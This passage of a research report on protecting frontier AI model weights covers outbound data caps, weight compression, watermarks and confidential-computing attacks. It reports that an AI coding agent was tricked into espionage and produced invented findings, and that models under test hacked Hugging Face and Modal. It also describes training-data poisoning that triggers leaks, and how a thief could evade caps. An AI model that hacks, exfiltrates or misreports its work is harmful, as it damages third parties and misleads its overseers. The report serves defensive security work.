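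Links between sites matter more as developers spread their work over several campuses. The cables may run for hundreds of kilometres across land and through equipment that neither the developer nor the cloud provider controls. RAND scores eavesdropping and wiretaps at only 2 for OC3, but 4 for OC4 and 5 for OC5, since states can often get help from telephone companies. Encryption protects against most of this interception, and RAND expects it as early as SL2. It doesn't help if an intruder has already taken over a machine at one end, so each site should treat connections from the others about as suspiciously as those from outside.

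A technician who replaces disks or a guard at a rented building may work for a contractor or landlord with much weaker security than the developer. RAND recommends reviewing suppliers' security from SL2 upwards, along with restricting and recording visits to the data centre. A supplier's security can change after a review, so the developer is safer if it also limits the damage a supplier can do, for example by encrypting the disks and keeping the keys itself.

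### What thieves are known to have taken

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed, publicly documented case of model weight theft as of December 2025. However, RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. Meta's language model LLaMA appeared online in March 2023, after the company had shared it with approved researchers. In January 2024 the head of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that one of its models had also leaked, and blamed an employee of an early customer. Both leaks seem to have come from people with legitimate access.

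The case of Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers, comes closer to theft by outsiders. The company suffered two breaches in October 2026. In the first, discovered on 6 October, someone used its internal credentials to get into customer accounts. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. Secrets here are the passwords and digital keys that programs use to reach other systems. Fireworks says the evidence links this breach to a criminal group.

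Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that the second breach began when the attackers compromised a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day they used the provider to reach those machines and run their own program, and obtained datasets and other AI-related data. Инк, a Russian business publication, reports that Fireworks listed model weights among the compromised data.

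If that is accurate, attackers probably gained access to somebody's weights. It isn't clear whose or how complete they were, or whether the attackers copied them. Fireworks gives developers access to open-weight models, so some of the weights may be customers' adaptations of models that anyone can download. None of these accounts suggests that the attackers took a closed frontier model.

The effects on Fireworks' customers are better documented. According to David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read drivers' licence data from a cloud environment that Uber had built for the supplier, without triggering Uber's alerts. Uber is notifying almost 150,000 drivers. The coding company Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a store of records from its coding agents. The records contained further credentials, which the attacker used to publish a malicious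 software extension. Arghire (2026), in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*, reports that the attackers read chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of customers' workspaces at Notion, which makes software for organising work, and that most of the transcripts couldn't be traced to a particular customer. So a flaw at one cloud provider or a stolen credential at one AI company can affect people who have no direct dealings with either.

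Intruders have also got into larger companies with much better security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. RAND's examples include the criminal group Lapsus$ stealing Microsoft source code, which Microsoft confirmed in 2022, and a breach at Google, reported in 2010, in which the hackers could have altered source code. These cases show that attackers can get deep into the companies that own many of the largest AI data centres, but not that anyone reached a frontier model.

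The Cathedral Systems, OpenAI and Google cases involved customer records or research secrets, and only the Google case has led to a conviction. In the OpenAI and Google cases, the accused already worked for the company.

The lack of a confirmed theft of closed frontier weights is only weak evidence that states haven't stolen any, because their most serious operations mostly stay secret. Even the victims may not know, since RAND says that most groups behind long-running, sophisticated intrusions go undetected for years. Copying a file also leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing to alert the victim.

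### Attackers who use AI

RAND warned in 2024 that some of its scores could change very rapidly, particularly those for social engineering, password cracking and all five AI-specific methods. The larger change since then may be in how many skilled people an attack needs. RAND's grades depend heavily on the attacker's staff, and even states have a limited number of hackers, although the FBI's director implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000.

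In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used its coding agent for espionage against roughly 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the operators tricked the agent by presenting the attack as defensive security testing. The agent then did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, from finding weaknesses to sorting the stolen data, while people stepped in at a few decision points.

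Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The model's reports contained exaggerated and sometimes invented findings, so the operators had to check them. The other tools were mostly free and unsophisticated. This suggests that the main advantage was volume, since a few people could attack many organisations at once. The account comes from Anthropic, which could see how the attackers used its model but probably knew less about what happened inside the victims' networks.

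Controlled tests show more clearly how quickly these abilities are improving. In March 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported on how AI models performed in a realistic simulated attack against a company network. Over 18 months the best public models went from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack. A full attempt cost about £65. No public model finished the whole attack, and the models' activity tended to be fairly easy to detect.

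By July some models were finishing a simulated attack. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their simulated corporate network takes 32 steps to get through, which would occupy a human expert for about 20 hours. Woodward and Rogoyski give the results:

| | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks, out of 10 attempts |
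|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Leading closed American models | 28.5 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |

The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer wouldn't get the same help from them. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack. The comparison therefore also gives a rough idea of what a thief would gain from stolen closed weights, namely a model far more reliable at hacking than Kimi K3.

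These results suggest that RAND's grades may somewhat understate what an amateur can do. At £65 (about $85) an attempt, the $1,000 budget of an OC1 amateur would pay for 11 attempts. If an attempt with Kimi K3 cost about the same and succeeded one time in ten, the amateur could expect about one complete intrusion into a weakly defended network. A frontier developer's cluster should be much harder to enter. An amateur with a good model is still much less capable than an OC5 operation, which can also bribe staff and tap cables.

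Woodward and Rogoyski argue that AI makes it easier to exploit existing weaknesses, such as missing updates and default passwords, but doesn't yet create access where basic security is sound. That fits the espionage case, but it fits less well with other evidence in their paper, which says that a preview of Anthropic's most advanced model had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser on its own. Updates can't protect a company from a flaw that nobody has fixed yet. In 2024, RAND scored finding such a flaw at 1 for amateurs and 2 for lone professionals, and those scores now look too low for anyone with access to the best models. Basic security alone offers less protection than it used to, but it is still worth the money because it removes the easiest routes in and makes a noisy intruder easier to spot.

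The model itself may also be a threat from inside the cluster. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were its own models under test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The same models also got into a customer account on the cloud platform Modal, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In August, Meta said that its AI had hacked another company.

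Woodward and Rogoyski object to calling such models "rogue" because the word draws attention away from the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. Their point about blame is fair, but it makes little practical difference to the defender, because a capable agent inside the network can do damage whatever the reason for its behaviour.

An agent can also leak secrets while doing what its user asked. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to a whole codebase might reveal restricted work to an employee who isn't allowed to see it. An attacker might poison a model's training data so that the model collects or sends out secrets when triggered. A developer can limit both risks by giving each agent no more access than the person it works for, and less if the task allows. The developer should also give agents their own credentials, so that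 the security team can tell an agent's actions from an employee's and cut off the agent without locking out the employee.

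## Limiting how fast model weights can leave

An attacker who has got past every other defence still has to get the model weights out of the cluster. Over a network, that means sending a file far larger than anything the model normally produces. If the operator caps the rate at which data can leave, the theft may take months or years, which gives the security team much longer to notice it.

In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) assume that an average user of a chat service receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. A trillion-weight model that takes up 2 terabytes is as large as all the text that 67 million such users receive in a day. Brown and colleagues credit the idea of limiting uploads to Ryan Greenblatt, who proposed it in 2024.

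But if a popular service has 100 million daily users, as Brown and colleagues assume, 30 kilobytes each adds up to 3 terabytes a day, which is more than the size of the weights. A single cap for the whole company would therefore achieve little, and the operator has to set caps much closer to the weights. If 12,500 servers each held a full copy and shared the work equally, each would send about 2.8 kilobytes a second. At that rate, 2 terabytes would take 23 years to leave one server. But a thief who controlled many servers could take a different part of the file from each, and the normal output of a site with 1,000 servers would be enough to carry the whole file in just over eight days. Caps therefore suit a training or research cluster, which has little to send out, much better than a site that serves the public.

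### How long a theft would take

Let M be the size of the weights, r the factor by which the thief compresses them, and B the rate at which the thief can send data. The theft then takes

T = M / (r × B).

If the defenders have the same chance p of detecting the theft on each day, and T is in days, the thief's chance of finishing undetected is

(1 − p)^T.

Brown and colleagues use the same model but multiply the size by their compression term instead of dividing by it. Their "compression ratio" of 1/32 is therefore the fraction of the file that remains, which corresponds to r = 32 here.

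The table applies the formulas to a 2-terabyte file, assuming a 1% chance of detection each day. The percentages are the thief's chances of finishing undetected.

| Rate available to the thief | No compression | 10-fold compression | 100-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kilobytes a second | 2,315 days (practically 0%) | 231 days (10%) | 23 days (79%) |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 231 days (10%) | 23 days (79%) | 2.3 days (98%) |
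| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days (79%) | 2.3 days (98%) | 5.6 hours (over 99%) |

Even with the loosest limit in the table, stealing the uncompressed file would take much longer than the 80 seconds it would take over the links to the corporate network in NVIDIA's design. But a cap that seems very safe for an uncompressed file can fail if the thief compresses the file well. If the thief can compress the file ten times as much, the operator has to make the cap ten times lower or improve detection to keep the same protection.

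An operator can also work backwards from the risk it will accept. To keep the thief's chance of success below 1% when p is 1%, the theft has to take at least 458 days. If the thief can compress the weights 100-fold, the operator must cap the whole protected zone at about 500 bytes a second, or roughly 80 words of English text. If better monitoring raised p to 10%, 44 days would be enough and the cap could be about 5 kilobytes a second. Spending on detection therefore lets the operator set a looser cap, which is easier for its researchers to work under.

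The rate B can be well below the cap. If the operator checks that everything leaving the zone looks like a normal answer, the thief can use only part of the traffic, which Brown and colleagues assume is at most a tenth. Without such checks, the thief can use all the spare capacity.

The least certain number is p. Brown and colleagues assume 0.1% a day for their own scenario and call the value highly situational. At 0.1%, a thief who needs 231 days finishes undetected 79% of the time instead of 10%. They also assume that p stays the same however fast the thief sends data, although a faster theft should be easier to spot. The formula is useful for comparing caps, but its percentages are not reliable forecasts.

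Slowing a theft has some value even if nobody detects it, because the model gets older in the meantime. After 231 days, the stolen model may be little better than a free open-weight one, though probably not if it is a model like Company B's.

### Putting a cap in place

The operator first has to measure what legitimately leaves the protected zone, which may include logs, monitoring data, backups and experiment results as well as the model's answers. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), setting up outbound limits required the company to understand how data was leaving its internal systems, which helped it detect and respond to attacks. The operator also has to find every path out, because a cap on the main connection doesn't limit data leaving through one that has been overlooked. In a cluster like NVIDIA's, the out-of-band management network is an obvious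 place to check.

The next step is to reduce the legitimate output. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft of a standard for RAND's highest security level, suggests several ways to do this. The operator can remove the model's reasoning from its answers, combine results before sending them, and keep systems that need a lot of data inside the weight enclave, the isolated part of the network where machines can read the weights. The protected model can also send out a short plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside the enclave then carry out.

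Suppose, with invented numbers, that Company B runs 10,000 copies of its research model and each writes 50 words a second. Together they write about 3 megabytes a second, far more than a useful cap would allow. If only 1% of that text has to leave the enclave, the figure drops to 30 kilobytes a second. Ordinary lossless compression would reduce it further.

Thiergart and colleagues tell the organisation to choose a cap based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects, so that a theft would take too long to be feasible, but they give no figure. A cap just above average traffic will slow the service on busy days, while one with room for the busiest hour leaves spare capacity at night that a thief can use.

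Thiergart and colleagues also want hardware to enforce the limit. If the limit is only a setting on a network switch, an intruder with the administrator's password can raise it. A component that physically can't send data faster than the limit doesn't have this weakness. They treat the hardware limit as the backstop that still works when monitoring has failed.

Even so, a thief can send 864 megabytes a day at 10 kilobytes a second. The operator therefore needs to compare the amount of data leaving with the amount its records account for. If customers received 500 megabytes of answers and 800 megabytes left the zone, the operator should investigate the other 300. Brown and colleagues think simple checks can work well on inference servers, because these do one predictable job and send their answers in a consistent format. However, the amount of computing each request needs varies a lot, which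 could hide an attacker's activity. They also cite research by Roy Rinberg and others on verifying a server's answers, which leaves less room for hidden data.

Finally, the operator tests the cap. Thiergart and colleagues build on a general NIST security control that calls for regular exfiltration tests. A test team could try to get a large dummy file out of the zone and record how fast it went and how long the defenders took to notice. The detection time would give some evidence for p, which would otherwise be mostly a guess.

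### How small the weights can get

Developers routinely compress models by storing each weight in fewer bits. They usually stop at about a quarter of the original size because the compressed model still has to answer requests quickly and well. A thief can accept a file that doesn't work properly and repair it later with further training. Brown and colleagues tested how much smaller the file could get under these looser conditions.

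They took small open-weight models from the Qwen2 family, replaced groups of weights with the closest entries from a much shorter list, and then trained the models further to recover lost performance. They tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits per weight | Compression from 16 bits | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
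| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | none | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | none | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.52 | 11-fold | 48.5 |

The smaller model, with 1.5 billion weights, lost only 1.6 percentage points at 1.15 bits per weight. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, though 16/1.15 is closer to 14. When a leading conventional method compressed the model to the same size, it did no better than guessing. The repair used a billion tokens (pieces of words), about 0.01% of the amount used in the original training. A model with random starting weights also scored no better than guessing after the same repair training, so the repaired model's knowledge must have come from the compressed weights.

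The exam score probably understates the damage. Brown and colleagues also measured how well the model predicted ordinary web text. Its average log loss rose from 3.28 to 3.69, which means it typically gave the correct next token about a third less probability than before. A thief who wants a model for long programming or hacking tasks may care more about how well it predicts text than about its score on a multiple-choice exam.

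The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 1.52 bits. However, its repair used only 50 million tokens, a twentieth as many, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two sizes. More training might have recovered much of the loss, but the experiment doesn't show that. The claim that a thief could compress weights 16-fold or more with very little loss of performance therefore rests mainly on one very small model.

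The paper's most alarming figure is 160-fold compression, for Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion weights. At 0.1 bits per weight, the compressed weights remained close to the originals. But Brown and colleagues didn't have the resources to evaluate the compressed model fully, so their work doesn't show how well it would perform. They found that larger models tended to compress better, as measured by closeness to the original weights. If this holds for performance too, frontier models may be easier to compress than the models in the table, so a cautious operator has good reason to allow for 100-fold compression.

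At 1.15 bits per weight, the best-tested compression result, a trillion-weight model would fill 144 gigabytes. Copying it out at 10 kilobytes a second would take 166 days, and if the daily chance of detection, p, were 1%, the thief would have about a 19% chance of finishing undetected. The calculation leaves out the chance that defenders would notice the extra computing needed to compress the model on the victim's machines.

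### Changing and marking the weights

A developer might try to slow thieves by making its weights harder to compress. Brown and colleagues tried this by giving a small model extra training that discouraged patterns shared between its weights, but it made compression only 3 to 10% harder. In the example above, this would lengthen a theft from 231 days to at most 255, which seems too small a delay to justify the effort.

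Brown and colleagues also tried an idea that Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2023. The operator keeps transforming the weights in ways that leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so that parts stolen at different times no longer fit together. But an attacker can reverse much of this with standard mathematics. Brown and colleagues recovered one layer easily, though recovering all the layers at once was much harder. They conclude that the defence isn't sufficient on its own.

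They prefer the forensic watermark, a faint pattern of changes to the weights that the developer can read later. In their test, the pattern carried a 128-bit message about when and where a copy of the weights had been used, such as which data centre. An accelerator could add the watermark to one layer in about a tenth of a second. They could still read the whole message after the model was trained on a further 1.2 million tokens.

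The watermark is cheap, as Brown and colleagues say, but they call it effective on the basis of a mild test. They didn't test deliberate removal, and they report no test of whether the mark survives their own compression method. A thief who followed that method would discard most of the detail in the weights and then train the model on about 800 times as many tokens as the watermark test used.

A watermark also can't stop a theft, and the developer has to get hold of the stolen weights to read it, so it won't help if a foreign intelligence service runs them in secret. Watermarks are more useful when a copy appears in public, as Meta's LLaMA did. If each approved researcher had received a differently marked copy, Meta might have been able to tell whose had leaked. A watermark is probably worth having for that purpose alone, since it requires so little.

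### Anthropic's outbound limits

Anthropic has published more about using such limits than the other developers discussed so far. In May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, it announced "preliminary" controls on data leaving the environments that hold its weights. Anthropic said its systems could block traffic when unusual network use suggested a theft. It expected to lower the limits over time until stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems. Anthropic called the measure experimental and described it as a step towards networks with no outside connection, which it thought might eventually be necessary.

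In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed outbound limits first among ten notable controls. It described them as network-level restrictions that make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. The limits were still on the list in August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), in which the security blog ai.rud.is describes Anthropic's next report. Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, so the outbound limits may have a weakness that only insiders know about.

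Anthropic hasn't said in these documents how low its limits are or whether hardware enforces them. This may be deliberate, as Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says that the public version omits some details to avoid telling attackers too much about the company's current protections. That is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't use the formula to work out how long it would take to steal Anthropic's weights.

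Both of the company's risk reports also say its protections aren't meant to handle sophisticated insiders or states with new chains of attack. According to ai.rud.is, the August report says no frontier developer currently has protections that can handle them.

Rented data centres make outbound traffic harder to limit, because each site that holds the weights needs its own limits. In 2025 Anthropic said its partners had to implement security controls equivalent to its own, and gave nine examples, such as audit logging and penetration testing, but not outbound limits. The list may not be complete, but a customer or regulator could usefully ask whether the cap applies at every site that holds the weights.

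### Where a cap doesn't help

A cap works badly when a protected system has to send out a lot of data. The assumptions that Brown and colleagues use for a model of about GPT-4's size show how quickly the advantage disappears. They put the weights at 3.6 terabytes and suppose that an attacker controls up to 200,000 customer accounts and can use up to a tenth of what the service sends them. At those upper limits, their formula gives these times:

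| What the service sends | Data per user per day | Theft without compression | Theft with 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 30 kilobytes | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and images | 1.5 megabytes | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, images and voice | 30 megabytes | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| Text, images, voice and video | 1.2 gigabytes | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The last row assumes half an hour of video per user every day, which Brown and colleagues describe as a hypothetical future use. But even a single image a day cuts the time by a factor of 51. With fewer fake accounts, the attacker would need proportionally more time, so one limited to 2,000 accounts would need 100 times as long.

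Brown and colleagues suggest separating the language model from the systems that produce sound and pictures. The machines with the valuable weights would send only text or other compact instructions across a slow internal link, and other machines would turn these into sound and pictures. This works if the language model is what mainly needs protecting, but it can't protect a model that produces video itself, because the video has to leave the machines that hold that model's weights.

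Training one model across several sites is even harder to fit under a cap, because the sites have to exchange updates, and a full set of updates can be as large as the weights. Sending 2 terabytes once a day takes an average of 23 megabytes a second, so an attacker who can use that link could copy the uncompressed weights in a day. Thiergart and colleagues require a different control wherever the weights aren't much larger than the legitimate output. For transfers above the cap, they propose moving encrypted disks between sites. They acknowledge that this may make distributed training infeasible, and leave it as an open question.

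Even a developer that trains at a single site has to copy each new version of the weights to its inference servers. If the training zone's outbound connection has a strict speed cap, a 2-terabyte release would take too long to send over it. The developer needs either another way to deliver the release or an exception to the cap, and an attacker who can trigger the exception can steal the weights at full speed. Exceptions should be rare and require approval from more than one person.

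Limiting network traffic doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk. Brown and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the attacker has no physical access. An operator can't assume this, particularly if it moves weights between buildings on disks to keep them off the network. It has to control who handles the disks and ensure that the people carrying them have no access to the decryption keys.

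## Protecting weights in use, on training and customer-serving machines

Encryption protects weights on a disk carried by a courier or on a cable between two buildings, but not while they are in use, because a chip can only calculate with numbers it can read. On an ordinary server, the weights are then readable in the host computer's memory and on the connections between chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) points out that an intruder could reach them through the host's operating system or the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine among several customers. Another customer on the same machine, or anyone with physical access, might also be able to reach them. In a rented data centre, the cloud provider controls most of these routes.

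Confidential computing narrows this gap. The hardware sets up an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, and keeps its contents encrypted or out of reach of whoever operates the machine. It also lets the developer check remotely that the isolation is on before sending anything valuable.

### From a key in the chip to a working model

NVIDIA publishes few details of its version. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how it works on the H100 accelerator from patents, public code and the traffic between the software and the chip. For a developer that runs its own key server, the sequence is roughly this:

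1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into the chip, where only a small security processor can read it. NVIDIA also signs a certificate for the key, so that others can check that the chip is genuine.
2. When the chip starts, each stage of its built-in software (firmware) has to carry a valid NVIDIA signature before it can run. The chip also computes a fingerprint of the firmware, which would change if anyone altered the code. It combines the fingerprint with its secret key to make a second key for signing reports.
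3. The host's Intel or AMD processor creates a confidential virtual machine, a walled-off computer within the computer. The processor encrypts this machine's memory with a key that the operator's software never has. The virtual machine and the accelerator then agree on keys of their own and encrypt the data they exchange.
4. The accelerator signs a report containing its fingerprints. A checking program compares them with the correct values, which NVIDIA publishes, and asks an NVIDIA service whether any of the certificates have been revoked. The host processor signs a similar report about the virtual machine. This step is attestation.
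5. The developer's key server, which may be in another country, examines both reports. If they match what the developer has approved, the server sends the key that decrypts the weights, in a form that only this virtual machine can read.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and passes them over the encrypted connection into a protected part of the accelerator's memory. If the model needs several accelerators, newer chips also encrypt the links between them.

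If all of this works, the cloud provider can switch the machine off but can't read the weights. The developer still has to trust NVIDIA a great deal, since it makes the chip, signs the firmware, publishes the correct fingerprints and reports which certificates are no longer valid. Attestation proves only which software is running, so a flaw in the approved software won't show up in the report.

### What current chips cover

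The H100 has two large security gaps, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025): it doesn't encrypt its own memory or the direct links between accelerators. Without encrypted links, traffic between chips has to take a slower, encrypted route through the host. The paper says NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, fixes both problems, but it didn't test this because no cloud provider offered Blackwell in confidential mode at the time. Asad and Grunseid later ran eight Blackwell chips with encrypted links, but they measured speed and assumed the security worked.

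In their March 2026 draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues identify two remaining gaps in Blackwell. Its memory isolation and code checks depend on the protected area in the host's processor, and commercial threat models (the attacks that makers design their products to stop) exclude physical attacks.

That exclusion is narrow for the accelerator itself. Gu and colleagues describe a threat model that covers an operator who taps the connection between processor and accelerator, installs different firmware or removes the accelerator. It excludes an attacker who opens the chip package to probe the memory inside, which would be difficult and quite likely destroy the chip.

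Dependence on the host's processor is a bigger worry. The virtual machine holds the weights before the accelerator gets them, so anyone who breaks into it can bypass the accelerator's protection. Gu and colleagues cite twelve studies from 2022 to 2026 that found flaws in Intel's or AMD's technology for these virtual machines.

They also tested how well an H100 keeps out a hostile host. They tried to read about four million locations in the chip's control area. With protection on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values, and no public document explains what those locations do. The chip encrypted the contents of commands but left most of the information around them readable, so a hostile host could follow what the chip was doing. It might also be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands.

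The leaks they list involve commands, data sizes and status signals, not the weights. They couldn't assess the path that carries most of the computing work because its software is closed. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, and tested a single server. Their method was sound because they ran each job with the protection on and off and changed nothing else.

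| Work on Blackwell chips | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Serving a model, well-tuned software | about 1 to 3% |
| Serving a model, standard or badly configured software | 30 to 40% |
| Training on eight chips | about 10 to 13% |

The difference between the first two rows is worth a lot of money. An operator that needs 100,000 accelerators without protection would need about 3,000 more if protection reduced capacity by 3%, but 50,000 more if it reduced capacity by a third. The loss is also greater for short answers than for long ones. In one test it was 14% for answers of 256 tokens and about 1% for answers of 2,048.

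The training figure probably doesn't apply to a frontier training run, which uses thousands of servers. In confidential mode, a network card can't write directly to an accelerator's memory, so data from another server has to pass through the host. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes a second on the encrypted path between host and accelerator. The network connections in NVIDIA's reference cluster can carry 100 gigabytes a second per accelerator, so the detour could cut the available speed by a factor of ten. Asad and Grunseid didn't test training across servers. They expect a new standard for connecting devices to confidential virtual machines to remove the detour, but the system they used doesn't support it yet.

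For now, the evidence for confidential computing is much better for serving than for large-scale training. This gap is less serious because a training cluster can rely more on isolation from the internet and on caps on outgoing data.

### Attacks on the trusted hardware

In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed TEE.fail, an attack they used to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD servers. In some cases these included attestation keys from fully updated machines. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025).

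The attacker has to open the server and fit a device between a memory module and its slot. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes an account saying that the attacker must also control the kernel, the core of the operating system. Physical access alone is therefore not enough, but a dishonest cloud operator already controls the kernel.

TEE.fail stole keys from the processor used to verify NVIDIA's chip, without breaking into the chip itself. With those keys, the researchers could pass NVIDIA's attestation while running work without any protection. A key server that accepted that attestation would send the decryption key for the weights to a machine whose owner can read everything on it.

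TEE.fail works on servers with the current type of memory. Two similar attacks from the same year, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on an older type, according to SecurityWeek. Intel and AMD published advisories, but neither plans to issue a fix, according to SC Media. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the way the processors encrypt memory. A proper fix would mean changing the hardware, which the paper describes as unrealistic as of 2026.

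Some attacks need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract a root secret from which AMD's Milan processors derive attestation keys. Milan is an older generation, so a developer can refuse to send weights to it. *πCreds* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers forged AMD attestation reports or gave a malicious hypervisor access to the contents of Intel's protected machines. Makers can fix many such flaws with updates, so the key server should require recent versions.

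The physical attacks call for a different precaution, a key server that accepts only machines the developer has registered. If it accepts any genuine Intel or AMD processor, an attacker can buy a server, extract its keys at home and use them to request the weights. With registration, the attacker has to get at a registered machine inside a guarded building. Registration costs little compared with the hardware, and it means that guards and locks help prevent attacks the processor can't stop.

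On this evidence, confidential computing is a useful barrier against a cloud employee or an intruder with remote access, particularly if the operator installs updates quickly. It is much weaker against an intelligence service that can get an agent into the building. Scher and Thiergart (2024) likewise warned in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

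### Designs that trust fewer parts

One way to guard against flaws in the host's processor is not to rely on it to protect the weights. Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design by Dhar and colleagues for AI server accelerators. The accelerator controls which parts of its memory the host may read, and the host can't override it. The weights stay encrypted until they are inside the accelerator, so a compromised host would handle only data it can't read.

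Ascend-CC also addresses a subtler attack, in which a hostile host combines individually harmless operations to copy data out. To stop this, the accelerator's firmware checks that operations run in an approved order. An operator could instead bundle many small operations into a few large programs and verify that none of the programs leaks data. This doesn't require the chip maker's help, but it makes the software harder to write.

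Thiergart and colleagues call both approaches promising, but say it is an open question whether they can work for ordinary training and research, and whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. They advise developers to talk to chip makers while a new chip is still being designed, because hardware security features take years to develop and this protection can't be added later through an update.

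The secure weight module, which Gekker and colleagues describe in their July 2026 agenda, would be a single sealed device that stores the weights and does all the computing with them. Its fixed hardware would accept a few kinds of request and return answers, without an operating system, hypervisor or driver. Today's confidential computing depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. A simpler device would have fewer places for flaws, and engineers might be able to prove mathematically that certain leaks can't happen.

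Banks already use sealed devices to guard cryptographic keys, but those contain fairly simple chips. A secure weight module would have to hold the equivalent of a full accelerator. Blackwell chips drew 960 watts in one of Asad and Grunseid's training tests, and the module would have to release that much heat while still blocking probes.

The module also needs protection against electromagnetic and power measurements, and must erase its secrets if someone tries to open it. Leading firms estimate that developing tamper resistance against states would take 18 months to four years. Gekker and colleagues think the complete module is probably several years from production. They suggest aiming for a performance loss below 10%, but nobody yet knows whether that is achievable.

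The proposal covers inference, so even with a perfect module, the weights would need other protection during training. The module also wouldn't stop distillation. Gekker and colleagues suggest making answers less detailed and adding carefully measured noise to them, but they know of no body of research that shows how to make this safe for AI models.

A quicker partial remedy for physical attacks may be to pair each accelerator with a secure processor inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. Scher and Thiergart describe this proposal as a way to verify treaties, but the same enclosure could make it harder to fit a device like the one in TEE.fail, provided it also covered the host's processor and memory. In November 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

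### Serving strangers from rented machines

If a malicious request exploits a flaw in the serving software, the attacker gets inside the confidential virtual machine that holds the weights. Encryption doesn't help at that point, and attestation would still show the software that the developer approved. The developer should therefore put logins, billing and file handling on other machines, and leave only a small program next to the model. A cap on outgoing data limits how much an attacker can steal through a flaw that the developer missed.

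The isolation that keeps an operator out also hinders the security team. Gekker and colleagues mention that confidential systems lack monitoring tools, and that it is unclear how to investigate an incident without looking inside the protected area. NVIDIA's confidential mode disables the usual tools for tracing what an accelerator does, because they could leak data. A developer should decide in advance which records leave the virtual machine, since adding more during a break-in would mean approving new software in a hurry.

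Confidential computing still suits a developer that rents from a reputable cloud provider. The provider can run the machines without giving its staff access to the weights, and customers can check that neither the provider's staff nor the developer's can read their questions. Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft and OpenAI are working to make it routine on Microsoft's cloud, and that Amazon and Anthropic are doing the same on Amazon's.

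Renting from several providers makes attestation harder because there is no common standard across different makers' hardware, so the developer has to write and maintain separate checks. The available hardware also varies by provider. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) lists AMD's protected virtual machines at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but Intel's only at Google and Microsoft. In September 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference* found H100 accelerators in confidential mode only at Google and Microsoft.

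The key server needs at least as much protection as the weights, because whoever controls it can have the weights sent to a machine of their choice. Using a different key for each site helps the developer cut off a single site. But even if the developer withholds the key, a machine that has already loaded the model can keep running it until it next needs a key. The developer therefore also needs a way to make machines renew their permission regularly and erase the weights if they fail to renew it.

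### Choosing where the full model runs

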